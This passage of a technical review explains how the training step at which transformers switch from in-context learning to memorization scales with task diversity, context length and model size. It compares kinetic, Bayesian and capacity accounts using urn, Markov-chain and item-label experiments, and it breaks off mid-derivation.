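# How the time at which one neural network strategy overtakes another scales with data and model size

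## Networks that learn one strategy and later switch to another

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. These changes reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. Many tasks can be done well with more than one strategy, meaning a way of computing the answer that an observer can recognize from the network's predictions. A network can learn one strategy early in training and replace it with another much later. The crossover time, $t^*$, is the training step at which the later strategy begins to explain the network's predictions better than the earlier one. Since 2023, several groups have measured how the change of strategy depends on training data and network size, and they have offered different explanations for its timing.

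Most of the experiments use small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which predict what comes next in a sequence. The two strategies are usually in-context learning, which solves a new task from examples in the input without changing the weights, and in-weights learning, which answers from information stored in the weights during training.

### Urns, and two ways to predict the next ball

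*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting simple enough to work through by hand. There are $K$ urns, each holding balls of $m$ colours in its own fixed proportions. For every training sequence, a program picks one urn at random and draws $C$ balls from it with replacement. The network receives the colours drawn so far, but not which urn they came from, and predicts the next colour. $K$ is the task diversity and $C$ is the context length. The experiments used $K$ from 4 to 4,096, $C$ from 128 to 320 and $m$ from 8 to 16.

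The memorizing predictor is the ideal predictor that knows the proportions in all $K$ urns. It weights each urn by how probable that urn makes the draws so far, then averages the urns' proportions with those weights. If $p_{d,j}$ is the share of colour $j$ in urn $d$, and $c_j$ counts how often colour $j$ has come up, it gives the next ball colour $j$ with probability

$$M(j) = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{K} p_{d,j} \prod_{l} p_{d,l}^{\,c_l}}{\sum_{d=1}^{K} \prod_{l} p_{d,l}^{\,c_l}}.$$

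The generalizing predictor knows only the distribution from which the urns came, here one in which every mix of colours is equally likely. It has no list of urns to consult, so it counts. After $i$ draws,

$$G(j) = \frac{c_j + 1}{i + m}.$$

(The appendix of Wurgaft and colleagues prints the sequence length alone in the denominator. The probabilities then fail to add up to one, and $i + m$ is the standard result.)

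Suppose 80% of the balls in urn A and 30% of those in urn B are red, and the rest are a second colour. Ten draws from urn A give seven reds. The memorizing predictor gives urn A a probability of about 96% and puts the chance of another red at 0.78, close to the true 0.8. The generalizing predictor puts it at 8/12, or 0.67. Suppose 100 draws from a new urn, in which half the balls are red, then give 50 reds. The generalizing predictor's estimate is now 0.5. The memorizing predictor considers only urns A and B, and these draws make B some 800,000 times likelier than A, so its estimate is 0.3. Tests on new urns can therefore distinguish the two strategies even when both do fairly well on the old ones.

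On the old urns, the memorizing predictor always has the lowest average loss. The loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the colour that came up, and its average reaches its minimum only when the predictor uses the true probabilities given the draws so far. During training, each sequence comes from one of $K$ urns with equal chance, so $M(j)$ is that true probability.

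The memorizing predictor assigns a sequence the average of its probabilities under the $K$ urns, which is at least $1/K$ of its probability under the correct urn. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of an observer who knows the urn by at most $\log K$, however long the sequence. With four urns, this bound is about 1.4 nats. The generalizing predictor has to estimate $m - 1$ free proportions from the draws alone, and its extra loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of draws. The gap between the two predictors narrows as $K$ rises, because a large collection of urns starts to resemble the distribution that produced it, but it does not close at any finite $K$.

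This makes it odd that a network would ever generalize. But the memorizing strategy requires storing $K$ sets of proportions in the weights, while the generalizing strategy requires only a way to count.

### The first reports

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gave the best-known early demonstration that the strategy a network adopts depends on task diversity. Each task was a hidden vector of eight numbers relating inputs to noisy outputs, and the network received up to 16 input-output pairs in a sequence. The memorizing predictor averages over the $K$ vectors used in training, and the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard fitting method that works for any vector. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely tracked the memorizing predictor's. With more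 tasks, the network moved towards ridge regression, which left its training loss higher than it could have been.

Training an eight-layer transformer on more sequences per task pushed it towards memorization only when the number of tasks, $K$, was below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$. Above that threshold, more sequences brought the network closer to ridge regression. This was surprising because one would expect more sequences per task to favor memorization at any $K$. A four-layer version had its threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. Raventós and colleagues interpreted the threshold as a sharp change in the algorithm that the network learns, but acknowledged that their runs were finite and used a decaying learning rate. Wurgaft and colleagues have since disputed this interpretation. In their urn experiments, networks at high task diversity kept moving slowly towards the memorizing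 predictor, which suggests that at least part of the threshold reflects when the experimenters stopped training.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning also faded in a different task. Their network received eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and a matching character always appeared among the eight, so the network could either copy the label from the match or recall it from its weights. The test sequences relabelled the characters at random as 0 or 1, so only copying worked. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak; Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks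 for 50 million. Researchers now use the term "transience" for the appearance and later loss of a strategy during training.

It is less obvious why the copying strategy should fade here than in the urn task, because copying already gives the right label on every training sequence and leaves recall little to improve. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, reproduced the fading in a one-layer transformer trained on item-label pairs, provided that the penalty on large weights was stronger for the attention part, which does the copying, than for the rest. They attributed the loss of in-context learning to that penalty. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that a penalty on large weights could make in-context learning last. The effect seems to depend on which weights are penalized, and a switch in an item-label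 task may not have the same cause as a switch in the urn task.

Describing a network can also take more than two strategies. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on mixtures of Markov chains, sequences in which each element depends on the one just before it. In urn terms, a task is a set of $m$ urns, and the colour of the last ball determines which urn supplies the next. A predictor can tally single colours (unigram statistics) or successive pairs (bigram statistics). With either tally, it can retrieve the best-matching chains from training or infer the probabilities from the sequence alone. This gives four strategies (unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval, unigram inference and bigram inference), each of which dominates in some region of task diversity and training time. *Understanding the Transient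 Nature of In-Context Learning*, a workshop abstract on the same kind of data, concluded that any generalizing solution is liable to fade if training can reach a better one that fits only the training distribution.

### The early race and the late switch

In all of these experiments, networks memorize when task diversity is low and generalize when it is high. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two boundaries between memorization and generalization. They trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains and tracked the four strategies over time.

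Every network began with unigram inference. When the number of chains, $K$, was below roughly 94, the networks then switched to retrieval and never acquired bigram inference. Above that number, bigram inference appeared abruptly, at a training step that hardly depended on $K$. The task diversity at which the outcome of this early race changes is called the kinetic threshold, $K_1$. Close to $K_1$, the outcome depends on chance. With 94 chains and 64 different random starting points, some networks acquired bigram inference quickly and others still lacked it after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between.

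The late switch happens only in networks that learn to generalize first. These networks infer from bigrams for a while, then gradually move to bigram retrieval, which has the lower training loss. The crossover time $t^*$ is the time of this switch. Gibson and colleagues found that the wait for the switch grows steeply with the task diversity $K$, and in their fit it becomes infinite near 7,000 chains. The capacity threshold $K_2$ is the task diversity above which a network would never switch. It is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never switch.

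The two events are easy to confuse because training many networks for the same number of steps reveals only one boundary, with memorizing networks below it and generalizing networks above. That boundary may be at $K_1$, or at the value of $K$ whose crossover time equals the length of the run. Longer training helps to distinguish the cases because it moves the second kind of boundary upwards but does not change $K_1$.

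### Task diversity and dataset size

"More data" can also mean either more urns (greater task diversity $K$) or more distinct recorded sequences (a larger dataset size $n$). In the urn setting, the network never has to see the same sequence twice, because the program can always draw again from one of the $K$ urns. If one instead recorded $n$ sequences and replayed them throughout training, the network could memorize the recordings themselves, even if each came from a different urn.

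Raventós and colleagues use "dataset size" to mean the total number of fresh sequences, which is the batch size times the number of steps (256 times 500,000, or 128 million, in their standard run). In the terms used here, increasing it means more training at fixed $K$, with no change in $n$.

In a nearly direct comparison, Singh and colleagues arranged 256,000 labelled images either as 12,800 classes of 20 images each or as 1,600 classes of 160 each. With more classes, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. Because the total number of images was the same, a trend fitted to that total cannot be used to predict the effect of the number of classes, or vice versa.

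### Three accounts, and what an exponent could add

In Nguyen and Reddy's kinetic account, separate parts of the network memorize and generalize at their own speeds, and memorization slows as the number of tasks grows. When there are enough tasks, the network generalizes first, then continues to memorize slowly because little error remains to drive further learning.

Wurgaft and colleagues model training as a Bayesian weighing of evidence between a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, with an initial bias towards the generalizing predictor because it is simpler. In this model, the network switches to memorizing when the memorizing predictor's better fit to the training sequences outweighs its greater complexity.

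According to the capacity explanation, a network of a given size can store only a limited number of tasks, and the switch takes longer to happen as the number of training tasks $K$ approaches that limit. Above the limit, the network keeps generalizing no matter how long it trains.

Gibson and colleagues argue that the kinetic and capacity accounts largely describe different events, with a race setting $K_1$ and storage limits probably setting $K_2$. This leaves the late switch below $K_2$ unexplained, and all three accounts could help explain it. Each allows a network to generalize first and memorize later, and each predicts a later switch when there are more tasks. Observing a switch or a delay therefore does little to distinguish the accounts.

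The rate at which the delay grows might be more informative. Two quantities follow a power law when one is proportional to a fixed power of the other, as in $t^* \propto K^s$, where $s$ is the exponent. Doubling $K$ multiplies $t^*$ by $2^s$, which is 2 if $s$ is 1 and 4 if $s$ is 2. A power law is a straight line of slope $s$ on a plot of $\log t^*$ against $\log K$. Where the points bend, one can still measure the local slope between neighbouring points.

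In an early fit of this sort, Raventós and colleagues recorded the step at which a network came closest to ridge regression before turning away. This step grew as $K^{0.47}$, where $K$ is the number of tasks, up to $2^{10}$ tasks, so doubling the tasks delayed the turn by a factor of about 1.4. The turn comes earlier than the crossover, so 0.47 is not an exponent for $t^*$. Above $2^{10}$ tasks they saw no turn, and quadrupling the training to 2 million steps did not move this threshold. If the 0.47 law had continued, four times the training should have raised the threshold by a factor of about 19. Under a law with exponent 3, it would have risen by a factor of only 1.6, which is less than one doubling of $K$ and easy to miss. The result is therefore strong evidence that the 0.47 law does not continue, but only weak evidence against a steep law.

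The accounts make different predictions about the slope. A kinetic account ties it to the speed of memorization, which experimenters can measure separately. The Bayesian account predicts a slope above one that can rise as the two predictors become more alike, and the capacity account predicts a slope that grows without bound as $K$ approaches a finite value. If the switch came at step 1,000 with 100 urns and at step 4,000 with 200, a power law through those points would put the switch for 400 urns at step 16,000. A curve through the same points that diverges at 450 urns would put it near step 3 million. Runs of that length take a lot of compute but are feasible, since Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and for 10 million with 512.

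## The kinetic account: a race between learning rates

The kinetic account is based on the fact that a network learns from its remaining errors. Once one part of the network has removed most of the error, the other parts have little left to learn from. Nguyen and Reddy expressed this idea in equations for a small transformer, derived a power law for the kinetic threshold $K_1$, and tested it. The equations also describe the later fading of in-context learning, but Nguyen and Reddy did not fit a power law to its timing.

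### Two sources for one answer

Their task has $K$ items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A training sequence lists $C$ labelled items, usually 100, and ends with an unlabelled target that is a copy of one of them. As in the handwriting task, the network can copy the label from the match or recall it from its weights. The network has one attention layer, which compares the target with the items before it, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary layers. With $C = 100$, the boundary between networks that memorize and networks that generalize lies near $K = 10{,}000$.

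To get equations they could solve, Nguyen and Reddy simplified this network so that each strategy has its own part. The MLP receives only the target, so it can only memorize. The attention head can only copy, and two numbers describe it: $\beta$ sets how sharply it concentrates on items that resemble the target, and $w$ sets how strongly the label it finds affects the answer. Each part produces a logit, a score whose sign gives the predicted label and whose size gives the confidence. The network adds the two logits:

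$$z = z_{\rm MLP} + z_{\rm att}, \qquad P(\text{label}=+1) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Random vectors with many entries are nearly orthogonal, so the head gives the copy about $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+C-1)$ of its attention. With $C = 100$ items, this share is 1% at $\beta = 0$, half at $\beta \approx 4.6$ and over 99% at $\beta = 10$.

The MLP and the attention head compete because their logits are added. Suppose the correct label is +1 and the network gives it probability $p$. The loss is $-\log p$, and raising either logit by a small amount lowers the loss at the rate $1-p$, so both parts learn from the same signal. An untrained network has $p = 1/2$. If the MLP alone then reaches a logit of 5 for the correct label, $1-p$ falls to 0.0067, and the attention head's signal is about 75 times weaker than at the start.

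### The condition for in-context learning to form

Training starts with $w$ and $\beta$ close to zero. In that region, Nguyen and Reddy approximate the average loss by

$$L \approx L_{\rm MLP} - \frac{q}{C}\left(e^{\beta}w - \frac{b\,w^2}{2}\right),$$

where $L_{\rm MLP}$ is the loss that the MLP would have on its own and $b$ is a number between 0 and 1. The quantity $q$ (their $c_1$) is the average probability that the MLP on its own gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes.

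The term $e^{\beta}w$ has two sources. Matching the target to its copy contributes $(e^{\beta}-1)w$. The remaining $w$ comes from averaging all the labels in the sequence, which is what the head does at $\beta = 0$. Since the target is one of those items, the more common label is slightly more likely to be right. With 100 random labels, guessing the majority is correct about 54% of the time. This small advantage pushes $w$ above zero, and once $w$ is positive, better matching starts to help.

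Nguyen and Reddy checked this by training on sequences with exactly 50 labels of each kind, which removes the majority effect. Many more networks failed to acquire in-context learning, and the threshold in $K$ rose a lot.

Gradient descent on the approximate loss gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{q}{C}\left(e^{\beta} - b\,w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{q}{C}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Both rates contain the factor $q/C$. A longer context slows the head's learning because the copy is a smaller part of what the head averages, and a better MLP slows it because less error remains.

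To find the formation time, take $w = 0$ at the start and drop the small term $b\,w$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $w\,dw = d\beta$, so $w = \sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$, where $\beta_0$ is the starting value of $\beta$. Substituting this into the second equation and integrating from $\beta_0$ to infinity gives

$$2\int_0^{t_{\rm form}} q(t)\,dt = \sqrt{2\pi}\;C\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

The integral is finite even though $\beta$ goes to infinity, because $\beta$ grows faster as it gets larger. This accelerating growth appears in the experiments as an abrupt jump in accuracy.

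Suppose the MLP never memorized anything. Then $q$ would stay at 1/2 and the left side would equal the elapsed time, so the right side is the formation time without competition. Nguyen and Reddy call it $t_{\rm ICL}$. With competition, the left side, $I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t q\,dt'$, acts as a clock that runs at normal speed while the MLP is guessing and slows down as the MLP memorizes. In-context learning forms when this clock reaches $t_{\rm ICL}$. If the MLP memorizes everything, the clock stops at a final value $I_K$, which Nguyen and Reddy interpret as the memorization time. The condition for in-context learning to form is therefore

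$$t_{\rm ICL} < I_K .$$

As a made-up example, suppose $q$ decays exponentially, so that $I_K(t) = I_K(1-e^{-t/I_K})$, and $t_{\rm ICL}$ is 100. In-context learning then forms at time 139 if $I_K$ is 200, at time 264 if $I_K$ is 110, and never if $I_K$ is 99. The formation time depends on $K$ only close to the threshold, and long delays occur only in a narrow range. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same pattern when they trained about 250 networks from different starting points with $K = 9{,}666$. The networks either acquired in-context learning fairly early or had not acquired it after some 450,000 steps, with few cases in between.

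### From memorization time to the threshold

To find how $I_K$ depends on $K$, Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs on their own to memorize between 500 and 50,000 items. The error fell fast enough for them to treat $I_K$ as finite throughout this range, and it grew as

$$I_K \propto K^{\nu}, \qquad \nu \approx 0.7 .$$

If the MLP had been unable to store all the items, $q$ would have levelled off above zero, the clock would never have stopped, and in-context learning would always have formed eventually.

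Nguyen and Reddy measured the memorization exponent $\nu$ and knew of no theory that would predict it. Doubling the number of items $K$ lengthens memorization by a factor of $2^{0.7}$, or 1.62, and ten times as many items take about five times as long. An exponent below one is slightly surprising. Each training step presents 128 targets, so if every item needed a fixed number of presentations, the time would be proportional to $K$. With an exponent of 0.7, each item needs about 19% fewer presentations every time $K$ doubles.

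At the threshold, the two times are equal. Setting $K_1^{\nu}$ proportional to $C e^{-\beta_0}$ gives

$$K_1 \propto C^{1/\nu}\,e^{-\beta_0/\nu},$$

which for $\nu = 0.7$ predicts that $K_1$ grows as $C^{1.43}$. Doubling the context length should raise $K_1$ about 2.7 times, for example from 10,000 items to about 27,000.

Nguyen and Reddy then trained the original transformer, without the simplifications, at several context lengths and many values of $K$. At each context length they fitted a smooth step to in-context accuracy to locate the threshold. The measured exponent was 1.41.

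This is a good test because the prediction came from a separate measurement, on MLPs that had no context, and its slope had no free parameters. The result also counts against a storage limit as the cause of this threshold, since the number of labels the MLP can store should not depend on how many other items are in the sequence. The agreement to within 0.02 is partly luck, though. Nguyen and Reddy give $\nu$ only as about 0.7, and values of 0.65 and 0.75 would predict exponents of 1.54 and 1.33.

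They tested the other half of the race by drawing new items at every step, so there was nothing to memorize. The median time to reach 95% in-context accuracy grew linearly with $C$, as predicted, in both the one-layer transformer and a two-layer one. They used the median because a few networks took far longer than the rest. The equations also predict these slow networks. The starting value $\beta_0$ is random, and formation time contains the factor $e^{-\beta_0}$, so a network whose $\beta_0$ is lower by one takes 2.7 times as long.

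The linear law does not carry over unchanged to other tasks. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues derived a formation time proportional to $C/\log C$ when the network predicts only the last state of each sequence, and their experiments with plain gradient descent agreed. Doubling $C$ from 128 to 256 then makes formation take 1.75 times as long. With the widely used AdamW optimizer and prediction at every position, formation time hardly depended on context length. The more general threshold law is therefore $K_1 \propto t_{\rm ICL}^{1/\nu}$, which reduces to $C^{1/\nu}$ when formation time is linear in $C$.

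### After in-context learning has formed

The race decides whether in-context learning forms. The late switch, whose time is $t^*$, needs a separate calculation, because once the head copies reliably, $w$ and $\beta$ are large and the earlier approximation fails. The loss is now approximately

$$L \approx r\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on $w$. The quantity $r$ (their $c_3$) is the average of $e^{-\phi}$ over the items, with $\phi$ the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label. It starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes.

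The factor $e^{-w}$ multiplies everything the MLP can still gain, so memorization slows by that factor. At $w = 5$, memorization is about 150 times slower than it would be alone.

Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and in-context learning never fades. The MLP may go on memorizing, but its success does not push $w$ back down. With the penalty, $w$ settles where the two forces balance, which is where

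$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{r}{\lambda}.$$

Nguyen and Reddy used $\lambda = 0.001$ to reproduce fading in the simplified model. With this value, the balance at $r = 1$ is at $w = 5.2$, and the MLP learns at about 1/190 of its normal speed. When $r$ has fallen to 0.01, $w$ is 1.7 and the MLP learns at more than a sixth of its normal speed, so memorization speeds up as in-context learning weakens. The copying strategy is effectively gone once $w$ is about 1, which happens when $r$ is about three times $\lambda$.

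In the full transformer, a stronger penalty on the attention layer made in-context learning fade sooner, but too strong a penalty prevented it from forming.

The assumption that the logits add also predicts how the losses on two kinds of test sequence are related during the fade. On new items with a copy in the context, the loss is about $e^{-w}$. On training items without a copy, the head picks some other item and uses its label, which is wrong half the time and gives a loss of about $w$ when it is. The average loss there should therefore be $w/2$, or minus half the logarithm of the first loss. If the first loss is 0.01, the second should be 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. In networks whose in-context learning faded, the measured losses closely followed this relation, which supports the assumption, at least in the one-layer transformer.

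### A sublinear law for the late switch

Nguyen and Reddy did not fit an exponent to the time of the fade, but their equations imply one if memorization has the same shape at every $K$ and only its speed changes.

Let $\tau$ be the amount of training that the MLP has received, counted at full speed. The assumption is that curves of $r$ against $\tau$ for different $K$ coincide when $\tau$ is divided by $K^{\nu}$, so that $r = f(s)$ with $s = \tau/K^{\nu}$. After in-context learning forms, each training step counts for only $e^{-w}$ steps at full speed, so $d\tau = e^{-w}\,dt$. The waiting time until the switch is then

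$$t^* - t_{\rm form} \approx K^{\nu}\int_0^{s_1} e^{w(s)}\,ds, \qquad w\,e^{w} = \frac{f(s)}{\lambda},$$

where $s_1$ is the point at which $w$ has dropped to about 1. The penalty $\lambda$ is the same for all $K$, so nothing inside the integral depends on $K$. The waiting time therefore grows as $K^{\nu}$, just as the memorization time does. The slowdown makes the wait much longer but leaves the exponent alone. With $\nu = 0.7$, doubling $K$ would delay the switch by a factor of 1.62, which is less than linear growth.

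The lower limit of the integral is zero only if the MLP has memorized almost nothing when in-context learning forms, which requires $K$ to be well above $K_1$. Just above $K_1$, the MLP has already memorized some of the data by then, so the wait is shorter than the formula gives. This effect disappears as $K$ grows, so the local slope should be steeper than $\nu$ near $K_1$ and approach $\nu$ at larger $K$.

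It is unclear whether the memorization curves coincide when time is divided by $K^{\nu}$. In their appendix, Nguyen and Reddy plot $q$ and $r$ over time for MLPs trained on different numbers of items, but they do not report the rescaled curves. The power law for $I_K$ does not show that the curves coincide, because $I_K$ is an area under the curve of $q$ and depends mostly on how quickly most items are learned. The fade depends on the tail, where a few badly learned items can dominate $r$. If most items took a time proportional to $K^{0.7}$ to learn and the last ones a time proportional to $K$, the measured $\nu$ would still be about 0.7, but the switch time would grow linearly. Replotting the existing curves with rescaled time would be an easy test.

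The law also applies only to tasks where copying gives a perfect answer. In the urn and Markov-chain tasks, generalizing leaves some loss that only memorization can remove, so the incentive to memorize does not shrink by $e^{-w}$. It does shrink as $K$ rises, because the two ideal predictors become more alike. This should lengthen the delay at high $K$, so the exponent for those tasks could well be larger than $\nu$.

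### Interventions on Markov chains

An exponent that fits is only indirect evidence for a race. Gibson and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the speed of one strategy at a time. In their two-layer transformers, the race is between unigram retrieval and bigram inference, with the threshold at about 94 chains. (A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities and an item in the other task has a single binary label, so 94 and 10,000 are not comparable.)

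Gibson and colleagues describe the competition slightly differently. In their account, the prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of two circuits, where a circuit is a set of weights that carries out one strategy. Training shifts the weighting towards the circuit that currently predicts better, and a circuit with a weighting of 0.1 receives only a tenth of the gradient it would receive alone. An early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have done better in the end.

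The first intervention slowed bigram inference, which, unlike unigram retrieval, needs the first layer to attend to the previous state. They multiplied the gradient on that attention by 1/10, without changing how the output is computed, and trained for ten times as many steps. $K_1$ roughly doubled.

In the second, they sped up memorization by adding a learned vector that identified the chain to the input of the second layer's MLP. The network no longer had to work out which chain a sequence came from, and $K_1$ rose about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues also compared training curves well below and well above the threshold. Slowing bigram inference did not change the speed of memorization, and supplying the chain's identity did not change how fast bigram inference formed.

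The first intervention is more convincing because it changes neither the network's size nor what it can represent, so a storage limit cannot explain why the threshold moved. Supplying the identity makes memorization faster, but also easier because the network has one less thing to compute, and this may explain some of the tenfold rise.

Neither result tests the exponent. If bigram inference had taken ten times as long to form and $\nu$ were 0.7, $K_1$ should have risen about 27-fold. A twofold rise would fit $\nu = 0.7 if formation had taken only 1.6 times as long. This is possible because, in the theory of Gibson and colleagues, the formation time depends mainly on matching in the second layer, which they did not slow directly. They show the delay in training curves but do not convert it into an exponent, and $\nu$ may differ for Markov chains.

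### Strategies that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two strategies use separate parts of the network and affect each other only through the remaining error. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that this assumption fails in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP. They used a smaller version of the handwriting task, with two labelled images in the context instead of eight.

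The strategy that eventually dominates in this network recalls the label from the weights, but it works only if that label appears somewhere in the context. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid context-constrained in-weights learning. To tell it apart from in-context learning, they swapped the two labels in the context. In-context learning then gives the label now attached to the matching image, while the hybrid gives the one from training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance gradually shifted to the hybrid.

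Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the context and copy it to the output. They differ in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows, so the second layer can find a label by its image. Later, each position in the first layer attends mainly to itself, and the second layer finds the label by the label's own identity. Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, and this hardly changed the behaviour of versions from the first jump in accuracy onwards. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network kept the strategy it had at that point.

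Sharing helped in-context learning form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning could work. The network got stuck on a long plateau, although under the kinetic model in-context learning should form fastest in this case, because with nothing to memorize $q$ stays at 1/2. The network learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data.

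That second layer might have kept traces of an earlier in-context phase, so another test used second layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. These also allowed in-context learning to form, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

So the assumption of independence is wrong for this network, but there is still a race. Singh and colleagues took versions of the hybrid-only network from different points in training and continued training them on ordinary data. In-context learning appeared temporarily in the early versions but never in the late ones, where the hybrid was already complete. A kinetic account predicts this outcome when memorization has too great a lead.

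Sharing could still change the exponents. If in-context learning has to wait for a part that the memorizing strategy is building, and that part takes longer when there are more tasks, formation time will depend on $K$. Suppose it grows as $C K^{a}$. Setting this equal to the memorization time gives

$$K_1 \propto C^{1/(\nu-a)},$$

so with $\nu = 0.7$ even a modest $a$ of 0.2 would raise the exponent from 1.43 to 2. The measured 1.41 leaves little room for such an effect in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network, where an attention head and an MLP do largely separate jobs. In a deeper network, the exponent could be quite different.

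The same experiments bear on why in-context learning fades. Singh and colleagues built a toy model in which training adjusts four vectors, $\mathbf{a}$ to $\mathbf{d}$. In-context learning uses $\mathbf{a}$, the hybrid uses $\mathbf{d}$, and both use $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The output of a strategy is the product of its three vectors, with every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the others, so a strategy works only if all its parts are right. If $E_{\rm ICL}$ and $E_{\rm hyb}$ are the squared distances of the two outputs from their correct values, training minimizes

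$$\left(E_{\rm ICL}+\mu\right)E_{\rm hyb} + \alpha\,|\mathbf{a}|^2\,|\mathbf{d}|^2 .$$

The last term, with strength $\alpha$, penalizes keeping both $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$. In the simulations, $\mathbf{d}$ had 160 entries and the others 20, which made the hybrid slower to learn. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ came close to its correct value and then returned to zero as $\mathbf{d}$ took over.

This model has no general penalty on large weights. In-context learning fades because $\mu$, which was set to 0.1, leaves it slightly worse than the hybrid however well the network learns it. When $\mu = 0$, the strategy that is learned faster persists. Singh and colleagues tested this in a real network by replacing the matching image in the context, previously a different drawing of the same character, with an exact copy of the image to be labelled. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed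 no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with the set-up of the 2023 experiments on transience.

This helps explain why the item-label experiments seemed to give conflicting results about the role of penalties. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the target is an exact copy of an item in the context, so in-context learning has no lasting disadvantage and only a penalty can remove it. With handwritten characters, the network must match two different drawings, which is harder, and recall can then overtake in-context learning by reaching a lower loss. The $K^{\nu}$ law for the late switch was derived for exact copies, so it may not hold for handwritten characters.

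### Whether diversity changes the formation time

The threshold law also requires the competition-free formation time to be the same at every $K$. The results of Gibson and colleagues support this for Markov chains above $K_1$. Nguyen and Reddy measured formation time in the limit of infinitely many items, so their measurements do not test whether it varies with $K$.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) report an apparent counterexample in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*. They trained transformers to infer functions from examples, using six families of function, such as linear regression and sparse parity (the product of a few hidden input signs). A network trained only on linear regression took 35,600 steps to leave its initial plateau. A network trained on a mixture of all six families left the linear-regression plateau after 1,900 steps, about 19 times sooner. Because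 the total batch size was the same, it had also seen less than a hundredth as many linear-regression sequences by then. Networks trained only on sparse parity were still on the plateau after a million steps, while those trained on the six-family mixture left the sparse-parity plateau within a few thousand.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of function families, which is a different kind of "diversity" from the number of tasks $K$ within one family. They drew new functions from each family throughout training, so there was no finite list of tasks to memorize and $K$ was infinite in every run. Their finding therefore does not contradict a constant formation time when $K$ increases within one family, as it does when urns or Markov chains are added.

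It does mean that formation time depends on what else is in the training data, which matters when applying the threshold law to mixed data. If a mixture made in-context learning form 19 times sooner and left memorization unchanged, $K_1$ would fall by a factor of about 65, given an exponent of $1/\nu = 1.43$. The size of the effect is hard to predict, since not every family benefits. When Kim and colleagues added Regbench, a task based on random automata (simple rule-based sequence generators), the other families formed sooner but Regbench did not.

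## The Bayesian account: evidence against complexity

Generalizing in the urn task always leaves some loss that memorizing can remove, unlike in tasks where copying gives a perfect answer. Wurgaft and colleagues built their model around this gap. They use rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains a learner's behavior as the best response to its data, given its limitations. In their model, the network's limitations are a bias towards simple strategies and an inefficient use of data. It otherwise weighs the strategies by Bayes' rule.

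### From prior odds to posterior odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds of memorizing versus generalizing after training equal the odds before training times the probability of the training data under the memorizing predictor divided by its probability under the generalizing one. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum of a prior term and an evidence term.

The prior term depends on complexity. Let $S_M$ and $S_G$ be the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs that implement the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues give each predictor a prior probability proportional to $2^{-S^{\beta}}$, where $\beta$ converts program length into difficulty for a transformer. With $\beta = 1$, every extra bit halves the prior probability. With $\beta = 0.5$, a program that grows from 100 bits to 400 loses only as much as ten extra bits would cost at $\beta = 1$. (The $\alpha$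 and $\beta$ of this section are unrelated to those of the last one.)

The memorizing program has to contain a table of all the urns, which takes about 65,000 bits for 256 urns with eight proportions of 32 bits each. The generalizing program has the same length for any $K$.

For the evidence term, let $\Delta L = L_G - L_M$ be the gap between the two predictors' average losses on training sequences. An ideal Bayesian learner would add this gap to the log odds with every observation. A real network learns less from each step as training goes on, and its loss typically falls as a power law, $L(t) \approx L(\infty) + A\,t^{-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues sum the $A\,t^{-\alpha}$ term over all steps so far to measure how much data the network has effectively learned from. This sum grows as $t^{1-\alpha}$, so the effective amount of data is $g\,t^{1-\alpha}$, where $g$ is a constant. If $\alpha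 = 0.4$, ten times as many steps provide only about four times as much evidence.

The derivation in Wurgaft and colleagues' appendix has a loose step, where it gets $g$ by dividing by the loss of the predictor in question. If each predictor had its own divisor, the two loss terms would cancel exactly and no evidence would accumulate. The model therefore needs a single $g$ for both predictors, which is how they use it. They also keep $g$ fixed as $K$ changes, although the losses used to derive it depend on $K$.

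The log odds on memorizing after $t$ steps are then

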